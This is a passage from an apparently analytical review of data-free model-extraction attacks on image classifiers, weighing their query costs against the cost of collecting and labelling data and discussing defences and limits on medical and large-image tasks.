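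The attack would also be hard to overlook. AWS allows five inference units per custom model, so at the same speed the queries would take up the model's full capacity for almost 17 days. Images of 32 by 32 pixels might take less time, but honest customers could well notice the delay before the owner noticed anything unusual about the images.

Many owners would not allow an attacker millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI models in which most could not be queried from outside, and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. But unlimited access was the second most common answer, so the threat varies greatly between models. They conclude that practical limits probably make attacks with millions of queries useless. This is convincing for models with small quotas, but the large commercial services evidently sell millions of queries to anyone who pays.

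### Queries to a device

Truong and colleagues point out that an attacker who owns a device containing the classifier pays no query fees. A device that classifies 100 images per second would answer 20 million queries in 2.3 days, and the attacker would pay only for electricity and the computer that trains the clone. Dziedzic and colleagues needed about four days for the whole DFME attack on CIFAR-10, including training.

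However, an attacker who owns the device can copy the weights directly if they are not well protected, and then needs no clone. Oliynyk and colleagues also describe side-channel attacks, which recover a model's exact architecture or weights from the hardware's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, think that careful redesign can close most of these leaks. Data-free extraction is therefore most useful against a device whose weights are well protected but which answers any number of queries.

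### Collecting and labelling images instead

A thief who wants a CIFAR-10 classifier can also build one. Shafran and colleagues price this option by comparing the owner's costs with the attacker's. If the owner uses $n$ images, each with a collection cost $c$ and a labelling cost $p$, and the attacker makes $n_a$ queries at a price of $p_a$ with generated images that cost nothing to collect, theft is cheaper when

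$$n_a\,p_a < n\,(p + c).$$

They treat collection as free, because anyone can download pictures of cats and trucks. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the 10,000 test images, would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. With 20 million queries, DFME would break even at

$$p_a = \frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00012.$$

The paper describes this as the result for Google's labelling service, but the $2,400 is Amazon's price. Google's would give a break-even price of $0.0001 per prediction. Amazon's 2016 price for a prediction was also $0.0001, so the attack would have roughly broken even. At the newer label-detection prices, the attack costs 5.5 times as much as labelling through Amazon and 11 times as much as labelling through Google.

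The newer attacks come closer. At AWS's prices, $2,400 buys 2.75 million queries, and DisGUIDE needed an average of 3.13 million to match DFME's accuracy. But an owner who labels the real images gets a classifier with about 95.5% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the clone, and doesn't need a complicated attack.

The data-free attacks compare even less favorably on this task with attacks that use surrogate data. Truong and colleagues trained a clone to 93.5% accuracy with at most 50,000 distinct CIFAR-100 images. Sending each image to AWS once would cost about $50. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, who had the victim's training images without their labels, reached 93.29% with 4,000 queries, which would cost about $4.

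Shafran and colleagues also calculate that an attacker with 5% of the victim's images, or 3,000, could pay up to 80 cents per query before labelling became cheaper. This comparison is weak because 3,000 images are too few for a good clone. In their experiments, even 10% of the images gave only 79.21% accuracy, compared with 95.54% for the victim.

The conclusion changes if the images are expensive. Suppose that a victim needs 50,000 training images and that an attack works with 20 million queries. At AWS's prices, theft is cheaper than honest development once collecting and labelling one image costs more than

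$$\frac{\$13{,}200}{50{,}000} \approx \$0.26,$$

and at Google's prices the threshold is $0.45. A scan that a specialist has to examine will almost certainly cost more than that. High query prices therefore don't rule out data-free attacks on medical classifiers. The doubtful part is the assumption that 20 million queries would be enough.

### Costs outside the query count

A published query budget normally leaves out failed runs and tuning. At AWS's prices, repeating a 20-million-query run in the same month would add about $10,000, and tuning on the victim model would add more.

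Accuracy can fall during an attack, so the attacker needs labelled test images to choose which version of the clone to keep. For an ordinary task, labelling a thousand images at $0.04 each would cost only $40, and would be enough to measure the accuracy of a 90%-accurate clone to within about two percentage points. For another dollar, the attacker can have the victim classify the same images and so estimate the clone's fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting such queries as part of the budget. An attacker without suitable images can't run these tests, so choosing a clone is hardest in the cases for which researchers developed data-free attacks.

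In most of the experiments, the attacker also knows the number of classes. Some attacks need the class names, and some may have relied on knowing the range of pixel values. A commercial service usually documents its classes and image formats, so an attacker can often look these facts up. They could be harder to find for a model inside a device, where queries cost the least.

### What the victim provides besides labels

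Shafran and colleagues argue more broadly that extraction is a poor way to save money. They claim that if an attacker already has suitable images, the victim only supplies labels, which the attacker could have bought elsewhere. They trained clones on different shares of the victim's own training images, using the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels from the dataset. All three gave nearly the same accuracy. With 30% of the CIFAR-10 images, the clones also learned at about the same speed, so the victim's probabilities did not shorten training either.

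They then added other queries to see how well these could make up for the missing images. On CIFAR-10, the extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker who had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one who had half. The attacker's original data mattered far more than the method of choosing queries.

A data-free attacker has none of these images, so all the information has to come from the classifier's answers to strange images. Shafran and colleagues explain when this can work, using the example of a classifier that divides a plane along the line $y = \alpha x$. Only the region with $x$ between 20 and 80 matters for the task. If the same line continues outside that region, two points anywhere on it are enough to find $\alpha$. If the boundary bends once on each side of the region, the attacker has five parameters to estimate and needs at least six points. With two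 more bends on each side, there are nine parameters and the attacker needs at least ten points. The boundary inside the region is the same in all three cases, but an attacker who doesn't know where the region is has to map the rest too.

To test this on real networks, they built victims that return misleading predictions for images outside the task. If the victim is confident about an image, it returns its real prediction. Otherwise it returns a false one, with the same wrong class for similar images so that the false boundaries are as smooth as real ones. Against these victims, extra queries were much less useful on CIFAR-10. For attackers with little real data, the clones were about as accurate as clones trained without the extra queries, or less accurate. The same happened with DFME's 20 million queries.

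The experiment is good evidence that data-free attacks depend on how a victim responds to unnatural images. They can hardly depend on making natural ones by chance, since Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% probability of falling in the region that matters for CIFAR-10, so 20 million random images would include about two. But the modified victim gives deliberately false answers, which ordinary victims don't. It is in effect a defended victim, similar to those that use Adaptive Misinformation, so the experiment doesn't show that DFME learns little from an undefended classifier. In the same experiments, DFME without any real images did far better than guessing.

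The benefit of soft labels depends on how much real data the attacker has. Shafran and colleagues found that soft labels helped somewhat when the attacker had little real data and the other queries were very different from it. The benefit is larger in fully data-free attacks. With 10 million queries against ResNet-34 victims trained on CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE reached 69.47% accuracy with soft labels and 58.72% with hard labels.

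Using the victim to label images can save money. Shafran and colleagues say the victim may not be the cheapest source of labels, but at AWS's label-detection price, classifying 60,000 images would cost $60 instead of $2,400. An attacker with unlabelled images would save 97.5% of the labelling cost if the victim charged that price and made few mistakes. A data-free attacker loses this advantage because it needs hundreds of queries for each training image.

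Their argument applies mainly to theft, since they measure only accuracy and exclude high-fidelity attacks. Someone preparing adversarial examples wants to know how this particular victim behaves, and labels from another source don't reveal that. In Beetham and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples from a soft-label clone fooled the victim far more often than those from a separately trained classifier. Paying for the victim's answers can therefore be worthwhile when preparing adversarial examples, even if someone who only wants an accurate classifier would do better to label some photographs.

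### Rare data and large images

Supporters of data-free attacks reply that CIFAR-10's labelling costs are the wrong comparison, because the attacks are meant for cases where the training data is unavailable. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that valuable models are often trained on private data, and that attackers could train their own model if the data were public. Truong and colleagues present DFME as a warning to owners who think a niche task protects them because its training data is hard to get. Shafran and colleagues partly agree, naming medical data as a case where the victim model may be the cheapest source of labels.

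The reply makes economic sense, but none of the data-free attacks compared here has been tried on a victim with rare or confidential training data. The researchers used public images of animals, vehicles, clothing, digits and traffic signs, and withheld them from the attacker. This is a fair test of whether an attack can work without the images, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work on the kinds of images that are rare. A frog and a truck differ almost everywhere, while two scans that call for different diagnoses may differ only in a small patch of texture.

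The review's list of datasets shows that researchers across the field rarely attack medical classifiers. Two of the surveyed papers attacked a classifier trained on Diabetic5, a set of retinal photographs, but both sent it real images from other sources. Raj and colleagues' attack on the gallbladder classifier used real ultrasound frames. Because these experiments assume an attacker who has some real images, they can't show what a generator would achieve alone.

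Large images have received a little more attention. The data-free papers in the review include experiments on CelebA (celebrity faces) and Food-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of food). Among the attacks in the table, DiMEx copied an STL-10 classifier using a pretrained generator. CaBaGE, which didn't use one, produced clones far less accurate than their victims on Tiny ImageNet and a subset of ImageNet.

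CaBaGE had at most 2 million queries in these tests, so the low scores don't prove that it would fail with more. But no result on large photographs matches DisGUIDE's 94.02% on CIFAR-10. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger classifiers, has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. This makes gradient estimates noisier. For the same number of directions, the typical cosine between the estimated and true gradients is one seventh as large. DisGUIDE avoids that problem, but its generator would still have to find useful images in a much larger space.

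Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that data-free attacks don't currently appear to be a practical threat to complex tasks, and note that none of the 47 papers attacked newer architectures such as vision transformers. The low scores on harder datasets support their conclusion, although part of their reasoning assumes query limits that wouldn't apply to a device. Testing an attack on a medical classifier with a few million generated queries would be more informative than another comparison on CIFAR-10. The queries would cost a few thousand dollars at the prices above, or nothing beyond computing time if the researchers trained the victim themselves.
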